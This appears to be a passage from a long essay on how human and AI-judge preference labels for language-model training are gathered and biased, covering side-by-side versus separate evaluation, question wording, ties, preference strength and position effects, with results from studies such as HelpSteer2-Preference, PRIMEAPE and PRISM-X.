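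The 45.5 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the procedure can turn guesses into an apparent preference. Each pair went to three to five annotators, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result to a whole number. Suppose that annotators who see no difference toss a coin between the two "slightly better" options. With three annotators, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the result then shows a preference. With four, at least three agree 62.5 per cent of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so the result shows a preference for every pair.

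Some of the 45.5 per cent surely reflects differences that the annotators saw, since real annotators don't choose at random on every pair. Some may also reflect a slight bias towards whichever response came second. Having new annotators judge the same pairs would show how many of these preferences recur.

Before any filtering, agreement on the preferences was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.878, above the 0.791 for helpfulness ratings, after Wang and colleagues removed outlying answers and pairs with no clear winner. Much of that increase comes from leaving out the disagreements.

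The reverse mismatch occurred in 7.4 per cent of all pairs, where the responses had different helpfulness ratings but no overall preference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among annotators. Zhao and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues' earlier finding that ratings and rankings from the same annotators conflicted on a substantial share of items. Among Hsee's students who saw both televisions or both CD players, six said they would pay more for one and then named a higher price for the other in the same questionnaire.

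Only some of these conflicts are evidence about joint and separate evaluation. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* saw both responses when they rated them, so their ratings and choices both came from joint evaluation and differed only in the kind of answer. In the programmer experiment, by contrast, every student named a salary, and only the number of candidates changed.

*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* varies both the number of options people evaluate at a time and the kind of answer they give, using gambles with a high or a low variance. People either chose a gamble to play or set a minimum selling price. Their preference depended on whether they evaluated the gambles jointly or separately, and the pattern was the same for choices and prices. A developer who replaces single-response ratings with side-by-side choices changes both the number of responses shown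 and the kind of answer, and can't tell from the results which change made the difference.

### AI judges and The Comparative Trap

There is direct evidence that AI judges can make more mistakes when they see two responses together. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the same judges on the same pairs of responses in two ways. In the pairwise version, the judge saw both responses and picked one. In the pointwise version, it scored each response without seeing the other, and the higher-scoring response won.

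The difficult pairs came from a test set called LLMBar-Adversarial. In each of its 319 pairs, one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge disagreed with people about which response was better. The last column is for PRePair, a remedy that Jeong and colleagues propose.

| AI judge | Errors, pointwise | Errors, pairwise | Errors, PRePair |
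|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.7% | 64.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0% | 32.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4 | 17.2% | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 14.1% | 13.8% |

In the pairwise version, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below chance. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the table, the difference between pointwise and pairwise was about six pairs out of 319. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may have shrunk further in newer judges, or it may appear in them only with subtler traps.

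The judges often noticed the flaw and picked the flawed response anyway. Jeong and colleagues asked them to write down strengths and weaknesses before choosing, then read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response.

Errors here are disagreements with the human labels, and at least one published example is debatable. The instruction asks for a witty headline that summarises a study linking spinach to intelligence. The label favours "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" Many editors would agree with the judge, which preferred "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!", a headline that has a pun and states the finding.

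Pairwise judging did better on ordinary pairs. Jeong and colleagues tested the same four judges on MT-Bench, whose responses were not designed to mislead. The judges' pairwise verdicts matched human choices 61 to 69 per cent of the time, and their pointwise verdicts 52 to 62 per cent.

Part of that advantage may come from the scoring. On MT-Bench, which allows ties, Jeong and colleagues used the judge's score as it stood, so two responses that both scored 4 would count as a tie. For the adversarial pairs, they used a finer score, the average of the possible grades weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The pointwise method therefore had a coarser scale on the test it lost.

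PRePair is meant to keep the benefits of both methods. The judge first writes an analysis of each response without seeing the other. It then sees both responses, together with the two analyses, and picks one. On the 1900 question, the judge would have to consider whether 366 is right before it could compare B's brevity with A's headings and bullets.

To test whether the separation mattered, Jeong and colleagues also had judges write the two analyses in the same format but with both responses in view. GPT-3.5-Turbo made errors on 62.4 per cent of the adversarial pairs this way, compared with 45.8 per cent with PRePair. For GPT-4o, the two versions gave the same result.

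PRePair needs an extra call to the model for each response, although a developer can reuse the analysis when the same response appears in several comparisons. It also didn't beat pointwise scoring for GPT-4 or GPT-4o on the adversarial pairs. On MT-Bench it did clearly better than pointwise scoring, but for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini it was slightly worse than an ordinary pairwise verdict.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that AI judges, like people, simplify hard decisions by attending to superficial features. Their experiment had no human raters, so it can't show that people make more mistakes when they compare responses side by side. Hsee's results suggest that comparison can lead people to make more or fewer mistakes, depending on which attribute was hard to evaluate alone.

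### Preferences that scores hide

AI judges of speech show the same sensitivity, and researchers can control exactly how two audio clips differ. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six such judges, five of which could compare two clips. One experiment raised a recording's volume by 6 decibels and changed nothing else. All five pairwise judges favoured the louder clip, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 would mean no preference. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave the two clips identical scores when it scored them separately.

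A second experiment compared concise and richer wordings with the same meaning. The judges preferred the richer version at a rate of 0.707 side by side, but it had no consistent advantage when they scored each version separately. Duration didn't explain the preference, since lengthening the concise clip with silence or repeated speech did not make it beat the original concise clip.

The gap between separate scoring and direct comparison was largest for added silence. A judge called UniSRM gave clips almost the same score with or without an extra second of silence at each end. When it compared the two versions directly, it preferred the padded one only 6.9% of the time.

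Huo and colleagues also played pairs of clips to 15 listeners, who favoured the louder clip at a rate of 0.612, slightly more than the judges did. They favoured the richer wording at a rate of 0.547, which could be chance. So both groups favoured louder clips, but the judges favoured richer wording much more than the listeners did. The listeners heard clips only in pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether scoring clips one at a time would hide their preferences, as it did the judges'.

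### Finer measurement or an artefact

With the dinnerware, seeing both sets corrected a mistake, because the larger set contained everything in the smaller one. With the audio clips, hearing both made the judges choose by volume, which has nothing to do with how good the speech is. You can't tell from the preference label alone whether the comparison corrected a mistake or caused one.

Repeating the comparison can rule out the kind of guesswork that may have inflated the 45.5 per cent in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but not a consistent preference for something irrelevant, such as volume.

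When questions have known answers, a developer can test which method better identifies correct responses. One group of raters would compare pairs of responses, and another would score the same responses one at a time. If the side-by-side winners are correct more often than the higher-scoring responses, comparison measures correctness more finely. *The Comparative Trap* reports a test of this kind on AI judges, which chose the correct response less often when comparing misleading pairs than when scoring each response separately.

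When there is no answer to look up, a developer can follow Huo and colleagues by changing one thing that shouldn't matter, such as putting a few words in bold in one of two identical answers. If raters prefer the bold version side by side but score both equally when they see them one at a time, the comparison made the formatting affect their judgment.

Hsee's study of CD players suggests another check. Students who knew the usual range of distortion favoured the same player when judging one at a time as other students did when comparing the two side by side. This is good evidence that the difference students saw in the comparison mattered to them. A developer could similarly give raters of single responses a few examples of weak, average and strong answers to the same question. If their scores then favour the response that wins side by side, the earlier raters probably knew too little to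 judge the difference. The earlier scale might also have been too coarse, which the developer could test by using a 100-point scale without examples.

A developer can test whether a difference matters to users by giving each user one response at random and measuring what happens next, such as whether they have to ask again. Detecting a small effect takes many users. For a rise from 70 to 72 per cent in the share who are satisfied, the trial needs about 8,000 users in each group at the usual statistical thresholds. A trial of that size is feasible for a habit that appears in thousands of responses, such as adding more examples, but not for a single pair. If a large enough trial finds no effect, the side-by-side preference reflected the raters' judgment rather than a difference that matters to users.

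The result would apply only to people who see one response. Someone who asks a chatbot for two versions of a cover letter and sends the better one is also making a joint evaluation, and a difference they can see only side by side is still valuable to them.

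## The question asked and the answers allowed

A rater can pick a different winner from the same two responses when the question changes. Suppose a schoolteacher who knows the full leap-year rule compares response A, the long explanation with a heading and bullets that wrongly gives 366 days for the year 1900, with response B, the two correct sentences.

- If the question is which response is more truthful, she picks B.
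- If the question is which is more helpful, she has to decide who it should help. Someone who only needs the number is better off with B, while a pupil who wants to know how leap years work gets nothing from B and most of the rule from A.
- If the question is which she would rather receive, she may well pick A. She already knows the answer, and she could turn A into a handout by correcting one number and adding the missing exception.
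- If the question is simply which is better, she has to choose which of the other questions to answer.

A more precise question doesn't help a rater who knows only the four-year rule and would probably pick A even on truthfulness.

### Anthropic's 2022 annotation screen

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, collected an early set of preference labels. Paid workers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the reply that was more "helpful and honest". In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply.

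Workers answered with buttons marked A and B, with weaker preferences towards the middle. The instructions asked them to use a small A or small B near the middle if the replies were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. Bai and colleagues then left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally, so a strong preference counted no more than a moderate one.

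Workers asked which response is more "helpful and honest" have to judge two qualities at once, and a worker who finds A more helpful and B more honest still has to choose. Bai and colleagues write that they didn't aim to define "helpful" and mostly let workers interpret it, but their expanded instructions give workers a good deal of guidance. Workers are told to "be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false." In an example about the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, an exact price of $317 is rated a terrible response because the model had no internet access. It is good if the model admits it can't search, and better if it also gives a rough estimate.

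Workers didn't always follow these instructions. Bai and colleagues expected little fact-checking, and report that workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63 per cent of the time.

A preference model trained on the labels had similar trouble judging honesty. In one test, it scored a confident account of American presidential elections, which got the number of electors wrong, much higher than a reply in which the assistant admitted not knowing. Part of the failure may have occurred because people wrote this example, while the preference model was trained only on text written by models.

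The two questions produced very different labels. Preference models trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a polite refusal tends to be judged the less helpful response but also the less harmful one. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the question, because the conversations also differed: workers in the second task were trying to provoke harm. Preference models trained on both sets of labels could learn both tasks.

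Asking for the more harmful reply also meant that each conversation continued from the worse reply, so the data contained many conversations that got worse and few that recovered. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to ask for the better reply.

### Three ways to change people's choices

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how much people's choices depend on how researchers ask for them. Participants learned a simple game in which a van drives across a grid. Each move on a normal road subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. They then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long.

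The researchers tried to steer participants towards one of two rules. The first, called partial return, adds up the points that the van collects on the path. The second, called regret, measures how many points the van has thrown away compared with perfect play:

regret = V(start) − (points on the path + V(end))

V is the most points a perfect player could still collect from a given square. Either rule can be used in the Bradley-Terry model by replacing the score with the partial return or the negative regret.

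Partial return and regret can favour different paths. Suppose a van can move three squares away from its destination and collect a coin on the last square, for a total of −2 points, or move three squares towards the destination, for a total of −3. Partial return favours the first path by 1 point. But the first path leaves the van six squares further from the destination, so it will lose 6 more points getting there, and regret favours the second path by 5.

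The experiments compared three interventions, each with a control group:

- **Showing the quantities.** The screen displayed each path's partial return or its regret, without telling participants to use the figure. The groups had 39 people for partial return, 43 for regret and 42 for the control.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. Each group had 10 people.
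- **Changing only the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had 9 people.

A further experiment, also with 10 per group, trained people in the van game and then had them compare paths in a spaceship game with different point values. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule.

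| Intervention | Rule | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantities | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
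| Changing only the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the quantities had a large effect, but it requires knowing the true value of each path. Researchers who already knew those values would have little reason to collect preferences.

Training also worked in the original game. But the trained groups saw different questions than the control group did, such as which path had "the highest score so far", so some of the effect may come from the wording.

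Partial-return training carried over to the spaceship game, but regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people with regret training rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, while those with partial-return training rated it at 1.2. The regret group was also less confident that they could calculate the quantity. Another possible reason is that the control group already followed regret in 72.9 per cent of its choices, which left less room for improvement.

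Changing only the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically clear only for partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, including luck. The question had no clear effect in that direction and instead moved people towards regret, which doesn't include luck. A new question can change people's choices in a way its author didn't intend.

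Choices that followed a rule more closely weren't always more useful for training. In the van game, the learning algorithm learned comparatively poorly from the choices of people trained on partial return, even though those choices fitted the rule well.

These experiments are small. In the question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 participants for poor understanding or inattention, so the results describe people who understood the game well. With 9 people in a group, one or two unusual participants could noticeably shift a percentage.

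The tasks were also sequences of moves in a game whose point values everyone had learned. Chat responses have no such values, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training concerns single responses, where the difference between their rules largely disappears. The experiments make it plausible that a few words can change what chatbot raters choose, but they don't show how much.

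### Forced choices and ties

A forced choice makes the rater pick a winner in every comparison, even when they see no difference. In training, the preference model's penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose. If response A scores 0.8 higher than response B, the model gives A a probability of 0.69, and the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. The penalty is the same whether a rater who chose A was certain or picked at random.

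A tie button lets that rater say so. One way to train on a tie is to average the two penalties, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do in their formula. The average is 0.77 for the pair above and would fall to its minimum, 0.69, if the two scores were equal, so training on a tie pulls the scores together.

Many developers leave ties out when they calculate win rates, which can make a small difference look large. Suppose that, in 100 comparisons, the first model wins 12, the second wins 8, and 80 are ties. Without the ties, the first model's win rate is 60 per cent. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, it is 52 per cent. Anyone comparing two published win rates needs to know which method produced each one.

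How often people choose a tie depends heavily on the question. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, each on five criteria. The table gives the share of ties across all languages and the exact questions from the English part, as listed in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

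| Question | Ties |
|---|---|
| Which response is less harmful? | 94.6% |
| Which response is more truthful? | 72.4% |
| Which response better follows the prompt and completes the user's request? | 42.7% |
| Which response is more human-like? | 38.4% |
| Which response is best overall? | 13.8% |

Most prompts were everyday questions, requests and news articles to summarise, so it isn't surprising that annotators usually found neither response more harmful. They found the responses equally truthful in 72.4 per cent of pairs but tied overall in only 13.8 per cent. In at least 58.6 per cent of pairs, then, they preferred one response overall but saw no difference in truthfulness, so most overall preferences in this dataset don't show which response was more truthful.

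Tie rates also varied widely between languages. When asked which response was more human-like, annotators chose a tie for 2.5 per cent of Hindi pairs and 95.1 per cent of French pairs, although the prompts were translations of the same 20 English instructions. The French responses may have been more alike. But 15 annotators and a lead covered all seven languages, so each language depended on a few people, and the French annotators may have needed a bigger difference before naming a winner.

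Frequent ties also complicate the scoring of AI judges. A judge that always answered "tie" would match 94.6 per cent of the human safety labels. Across all criteria and languages, always giving the most common human answer matched 66.0 per cent of the labels, and only one of the twelve AI judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested did better. They therefore rely mainly on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on A, B and tie.

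On Arena, a voter might choose a tie because both responses are excellent, because they have different faults that are about equally serious, or because the voter can't tell which is right. If both models say that 1900 had 365 days, a tie mostly shows that the question was too easy to separate them. A tie between two correct solutions to a hard problem is better evidence that the models are equally capable. A scoring system that gives each model half a win treats both ties the same.

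Ou and colleagues separate indifference, where someone finds two options equally good, from an incomplete preference, where someone hasn't been able to decide. All six interfaces they tested had an "I don't know" option. But of the nine methods they list for learning from people's feedback, only one could represent indifference and none could represent an incomplete preference. Adding an "I don't know" option achieves little if the algorithm treats that answer the same as indifference.

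### "Both good" and "both bad"

Replacing the tie with "both are good" and "both are bad" lets raters record the quality of the pair as a whole, but a rater who picks either option doesn't record which response is better. Suppose the question is how many days 1900 had. One response says 366 and clearly explains the four-year rule, and the other just says 12. A rater who marks both as bad correctly records that neither is acceptable, but not that the first is much closer to the truth. A developer who wants both facts can ask separately which response is better and whether that response is good enough to use.

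The extra information is often discarded before anyone uses it. In the English data for the 2025 task, annotators could choose "Both are good" or "Both are bad". The later benchmark records only A, B or a tie. The tie presumably combines the two "both" answers, so a tie on truthfulness could mean that both responses were accurate or that both were false.

Anthropic's procedure had a similar effect because it discarded the weakest preferences, whether both responses were excellent or both were terrible. Using "both bad" judgments in training requires a fixed reference point, such as a minimum score that both responses must fall below.

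### Degrees of preference

A scale that runs from "much better" to "slightly better" records how strong a preference is, which a simple choice between two responses does not. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, had 20 people each judge the same 600 pairs of AI-made phone screens. Participants could rate one screen "better" or "much better", with no neutral option. Strong choices agreed with the majority 77.7 per cent of the time and weak choices 66.9 per cent, so the stated strength carried information.

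Participants used the scale very differently. One person chose "much better" in 0.17 per cent of pairs and another in 93.67 per cent. If a developer gave "much better" twice the weight of "better", the second person would have nearly twice the influence of the first.

One solution is to compare the strength of each choice only with that of the same person's other choices. Kaufmann and colleagues rank the comparisons within each group, which could be all of one rater's choices, from the strongest preference to the weakest. They then train the preference model to produce score differences that fit this ranking. Their method can infer strength from response times, but it should also work with labels like "better" and "much better", since it can use any sign of strength that is reliable within a group.

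Suppose a rater says "much better" for one pair and "better" for another. Let s₁ and s₂ be the score differences between winner and loser in those pairs. The method adds an imaginary item with a score of zero at the bottom of the ranking, and the probability of the rater's ranking is:

P = [exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

If the model gives the strong preference a difference of 1.7 and the weak one 0.5, P is about 0.42. If the two differences are swapped, P falls to about 0.17. Training therefore favours a larger difference for the stronger preference. The standard Bradley-Terry method gives a combined probability of about 0.53 in both cases, because it uses only which response won each comparison.

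A strength scale still can't show why a preference is strong.

### Separate criteria and written reasons

Judging several criteria separately reveals some of the reasons behind a choice. In 225 of the PRIMEAPE pairs, or 10.2 per cent, annotators preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on a different one. A single overall label would hide this conflict. For the 1900 pair, separate labels could show that A wins on completeness and B on truthfulness.

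The main drawback of asking separate questions is the time it takes. Annotators took an average of 12 minutes per pair, including five choices, five written reasons and any fact-checking. The answers also may not be independent, since a rater who likes A's explanation may be inclined to think A is more truthful too.

Separate labels also don't specify how much each criterion should count. A developer can train one preference model per criterion and choose the weights, or mix the labels so that their proportions in the data determine the weights. Both methods involve weighing truthfulness against completeness. When raters are asked which response is better overall, each rater does this weighing, usually without recording it.

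Written reasons keep the most detail. If a rater picks A and writes "1900 is divisible by 4", a developer can see that the rater didn't know the full leap-year rule, and can correct or discard the label. In PRIMEAPE, either the leader of the annotation team or another annotator reviewed each submission.

Asking people for their reasons can also show what they disagree about. Peng and colleagues asked 13 of their participants to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. The participants often mentioned the same feature but valued it differently. Some wanted a dark screen and others a light one, and some wanted a simple layout and others a complete one. Someone who saw only a vote of 10 to 10 might have concluded that the screens were equally good or that people were guessing.

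The usual training methods for preference models cannot directly use the written reasons people give for their choices. Someone has to read the reasons, or sort them into categories as Peng and colleagues did with help from GPT-5, before they can affect a score. People may also be wrong about why they chose a response. Reasons from an AI judge need separate checking, because the judge can write a supporting reason for a verdict that people disagree with.

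### Telling raters what to value

Developers can leave the meaning of "better" to raters or give them a standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for steering raters toward a standard. Every method of learning from preferences assumes some rule about how people choose. If people follow a different rule, a developer can look for one that describes them better or help them follow the assumed one. Helping them follow the assumed rule also makes their labels easier to interpret. For example, a developer who has asked raters to look up the number of days in 1900 has a good idea of what a vote for B means.

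They also point out that an open question isn't neutral. They cite studies in which annotators interpreted principles such as helpfulness in different ways, and others in which people changed their choices because they believed they were training an AI system. On this view, collecting preferences is a kind of survey that someone has to design.

The objection is that a standard decides in advance part of what the survey was supposed to find out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing people's underlying values. That is a fair description of the van game, where the researchers had taught everyone the same point values. It is harder to establish for a letter of condolence, because if the instructions tell raters to prefer warm letters, the labels can't be used to tell whether the raters wanted warmth or were following the instructions.

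People follow rules they don't fully accept. In the van game, participants trained to choose by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, where 1 meant they always disagreed and 7 that they always agreed. Even so, 75.5 per cent of their choices followed it. Participants trained on regret rated their agreement at 6.3, and about the same share of their choices followed their rule, so the choices alone would not have shown which group agreed more with its rule.

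Steering raters seems easiest to justify when there is a fact to check or a policy the developer has to set anyway. Telling raters to check the calendar doesn't override their taste, and a company has to decide whether its chatbot should refuse to help with a burglary. The case for steering is much weaker on matters of taste. If Peng and colleagues had told everyone to prefer light screens, their participants would have agreed more often, but the labels would have been less useful for designing screens that people like.

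A standard can also be wrong or have unintended effects. The rating guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tell annotators to judge helpfulness without considering safety, so a high helpfulness score clearly doesn't endorse a dangerous answer. But under the same guidelines, responses "lacking depth and detailed content" should get 0 out of 3 for helpfulness. This rule may be aimed at bare refusals, but raters who applied it literally to the question about 1900 would all give 0 to response B, even though it is correct.

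## Which response comes first, and where it sits

A rater can choose differently when two responses swap places. This is called a position effect if the change comes only from where or in what order the responses appear. For example, a rater who knows nothing about leap years and reads response A first will learn from it that every fourth year is a leap year, so B's "It was not a leap year" will look like a mistake. If they read B first, they already know that the extra day is in dispute and may read A with more suspicion.

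A response can be "first" on a screen because it sits on the left or at the top, because the rater reads it before the other, or because it finishes loading sooner. These often go together, since people who read English tend to start at the top left, but a rater may start with the right-hand response because it is shorter. An AI judge receives both responses in one stretch of text, so only their order in that text, or labels such as "A" and "B", can produce a position effect.

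### Position effects in people

The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent, a difference of 5.1 points. They called the second response "slightly better" in 18.5 per cent of pairs and the first in 14.8 per cent, which accounts for most of the difference.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the annotators' preference for the second response. The response that annotators read later may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators' helpfulness ratings favoured the second response by a similar amount, as they would if those responses were better. But the annotators gave those ratings with both responses in view, so position could have affected the ratings too. Showing the same pairs to new annotators in the opposite order would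 help to distinguish the two explanations.

The annotators for PRIMEAPE, by contrast, preferred response A in 58 to 64 per cent of judgements, excluding ties, on every criterion except safety. Mikhailov and colleagues don't attribute this to position, and their data can't show whether position caused it, because only one annotator labelled each pair.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four models at once, in four randomly ordered panels, and to rank them after at least two minutes of conversation. If position had no effect, each panel would come top about 25 per cent of the time. The first three positions came top in 24.1, 23.2 and 24.1 per cent of trials, and the last in 28.6 per cent. Because the order was random, this difference can't be put down to better models happening to sit in one position. Kirk and colleagues call it a mild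 rightward bias and suggest that it reflects how readers of left-to-right languages spread their attention. This is good evidence of a small effect with four panels, but people comparing two responses may not favour the one on the right.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* and *PRISM-X* report only overall leanings. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in many languages, tested individual verdicts by repeating 10 per cent of its comparisons with the options swapped. On average, more than 90 per cent of the human verdicts stayed the same. Position probably caused only some of the changes, since people sometimes change their minds even when the order stays the same.

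### Position effects in AI judges

Researchers can easily show an AI judge the same two responses in both orders, because it retains nothing from the first comparison. Mikhailov and colleagues did this with twelve judges. On average, the judges chose whichever response came first, even when the order was swapped, in 15.0 per cent of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2 per cent. The table shows the results for six of the judges.

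| AI judge | First slot chosen in both orders | Second slot chosen in both orders | Verdict unchanged by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

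In the remaining comparisons, the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Qwen3-32B favoured neither slot overall, yet it changed its verdict in almost a third of comparisons. The effect also varied with the question, which the average doesn't show. It was strongest when judges decided which response better followed the prompt and weakest when they decided which was more human-like.

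Other judges lean towards the second response. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), all three AI judges favoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 per cent of the time. People chose it almost exactly 50 per cent of the time, but this may not be evidence of how position affected them. If the researchers shuffled the responses after people had voted, the preferred response would appear second half the time, whichever position the voters had favoured.

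Judges given the same instructions can differ in the direction of their position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that graded a text by picking one of five descriptions from a shuffled list. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first description too often, Gemma-3-27B picked the last too often, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

*PRISM-X* compares people directly with an AI system. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same four models, again in random order. When GPT-4o read the real participants' conversations, it ranked the first model best in 33.8 per cent of trials and the last in 15.0 per cent. When it held the conversations itself, the figures were 44.9 and 7.2 per cent. People had slightly favoured the last position, so a correction based on GPT-4o's choices would have increased the bias in the human results.

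Position can also decide a large share of an AI system's choices. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which language models chose between two descriptions of a product, a scientific paper or a film, one written by a person and one by a model. Each pair appeared in both orders. In the median of 27 runs, order decided 40 per cent of the items, and the range was 8 to 84 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first description 92 per cent of the time in one run. GPT-3.5 made the same set of film choices twice in one day, and picked the first description 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in the other. These are older models and the texts were not chatbot responses, so the 40 per cent shows that the effect can be large but is not an estimate for current judges.

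Position matters most when the responses are close in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that swapping the order of two responses changed GPT-4's verdict more often when its scores for them differed by a point or less. Developers also most need a judge for these close pairs, since they can usually see a large difference themselves.

### Counterbalancing 100 pairs

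Counterbalancing means showing each pair in both orders, or choosing the order at random. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 prompts, and a judge compares every pair in both orders:

| Result over both orders | Pairs | Winner when A comes first | Winner when A comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins both times | 35 | A | A |
| B wins both times | 25 | B | B |
| The first slot wins both times | 30 | A | B |
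| The second slot wins both times | 10 | B | A |

If model A always comes first, it wins 35 + 30 = 65 pairs, or 65 per cent. If it always comes second, it wins 35 + 10 = 45 pairs and appears weaker. The average over both orders is 55 per cent. Model A wins 35 of the 60 pairs that the judge decided by content, or about 58 per cent.

Averaging the results from the two orders counts each of the 40 pairs decided by order as a tie, because each model wins once. The 58 per cent figure leaves those pairs out, which makes A's lead look larger, as other win rates that exclude ties also do.

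The first slot wins 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60 per cent. This overall lean doesn't show that order decided 40 pairs. If the first slot had won both times in 20 pairs and the second slot both times in another 20, each slot would have won half the comparisons, even though order still decided 40 pairs. For the same reason, the 5.1-point difference in *HelpSteer2-Preference* doesn't show how many of its labels would have changed in the opposite order, even if position caused the whole difference.

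### Why randomising doesn't correct a single label

Showing every pair twice doubles the number of judgments, and a human rater may remember the first showing. Many developers therefore show each pair once and choose the order of the two responses at random. In the example, model A would then win about 55 of the 100 pairs, 35 on content and about 20 because the order favored it. The order would favor B about as often, so the average is right.

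Each label still records a choice made with the responses in one particular order. About 20 of A's 55 wins, or 36 per cent, would have gone to B if the random draw had put the responses in the opposite order, and the labels don't identify which ones. A developer who opens one pair to see why A won may be studying a win that came from A's position on the screen.

A preference model trained on these labels has a similar problem. Random order keeps the preference model from learning to favour a model whose responses always appeared in the better position. But the 40 labels decided by order still go to A or B more or less by chance, so they affect the scores much as ties would.

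Showing a pair in both orders identifies the verdicts that changed, but some would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models repeat each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. Yagubyan also describes randomising the order across repeats, so position may account for some of these differences. Chance alone should make the first slot win both times about as often as the second. The gap between 30 pairs and 10 in the example therefore points to a real lean towards one slot, though up to about 20 of the 40 changed verdicts could be due to chance.

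Discarding verdicts that change with the order can help or hurt. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had AI judges pick the best of three or four generated images and compared their picks with human ratings. The smaller of two Qwen judges picked the first image in 48.8 per cent of calls, compared with 27.8 per cent expected by chance. For a request to show a Chilean family lunch, it picked the first image in all three orders, so the order alone determined whether the chosen image had a rating of 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 out of 1. It made the same choice in every order for 40.3 per cent of prompts. On those prompts it did much better than a random pick, and on the rest it did slightly worse. The larger judge had almost no position bias, and discarding its changed verdicts mostly removed good choices.

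Taking a majority vote over the three orders improved the smaller judge's picks without discarding any prompts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* similarly found that counterbalancing removed the lean in every case but brought judges closer to human ratings only when they had been strongly biased.

A developer can also estimate the position effect directly. One way is to add a term g to the Bradley-Terry model for the advantage of the first slot:

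P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_first − r_second + g)))

If g is zero, order makes no difference. If g is positive, the first response wins more than half the time even when the two scores are equal. *DIAL* (2026) uses a paired-comparison model to estimate the order effect in several AI judges separately from people's preferences, which it then estimates from a limited number of human comparisons. Any estimate of the order effect applies to the judges and displays that produced it.

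### Copilot Arena

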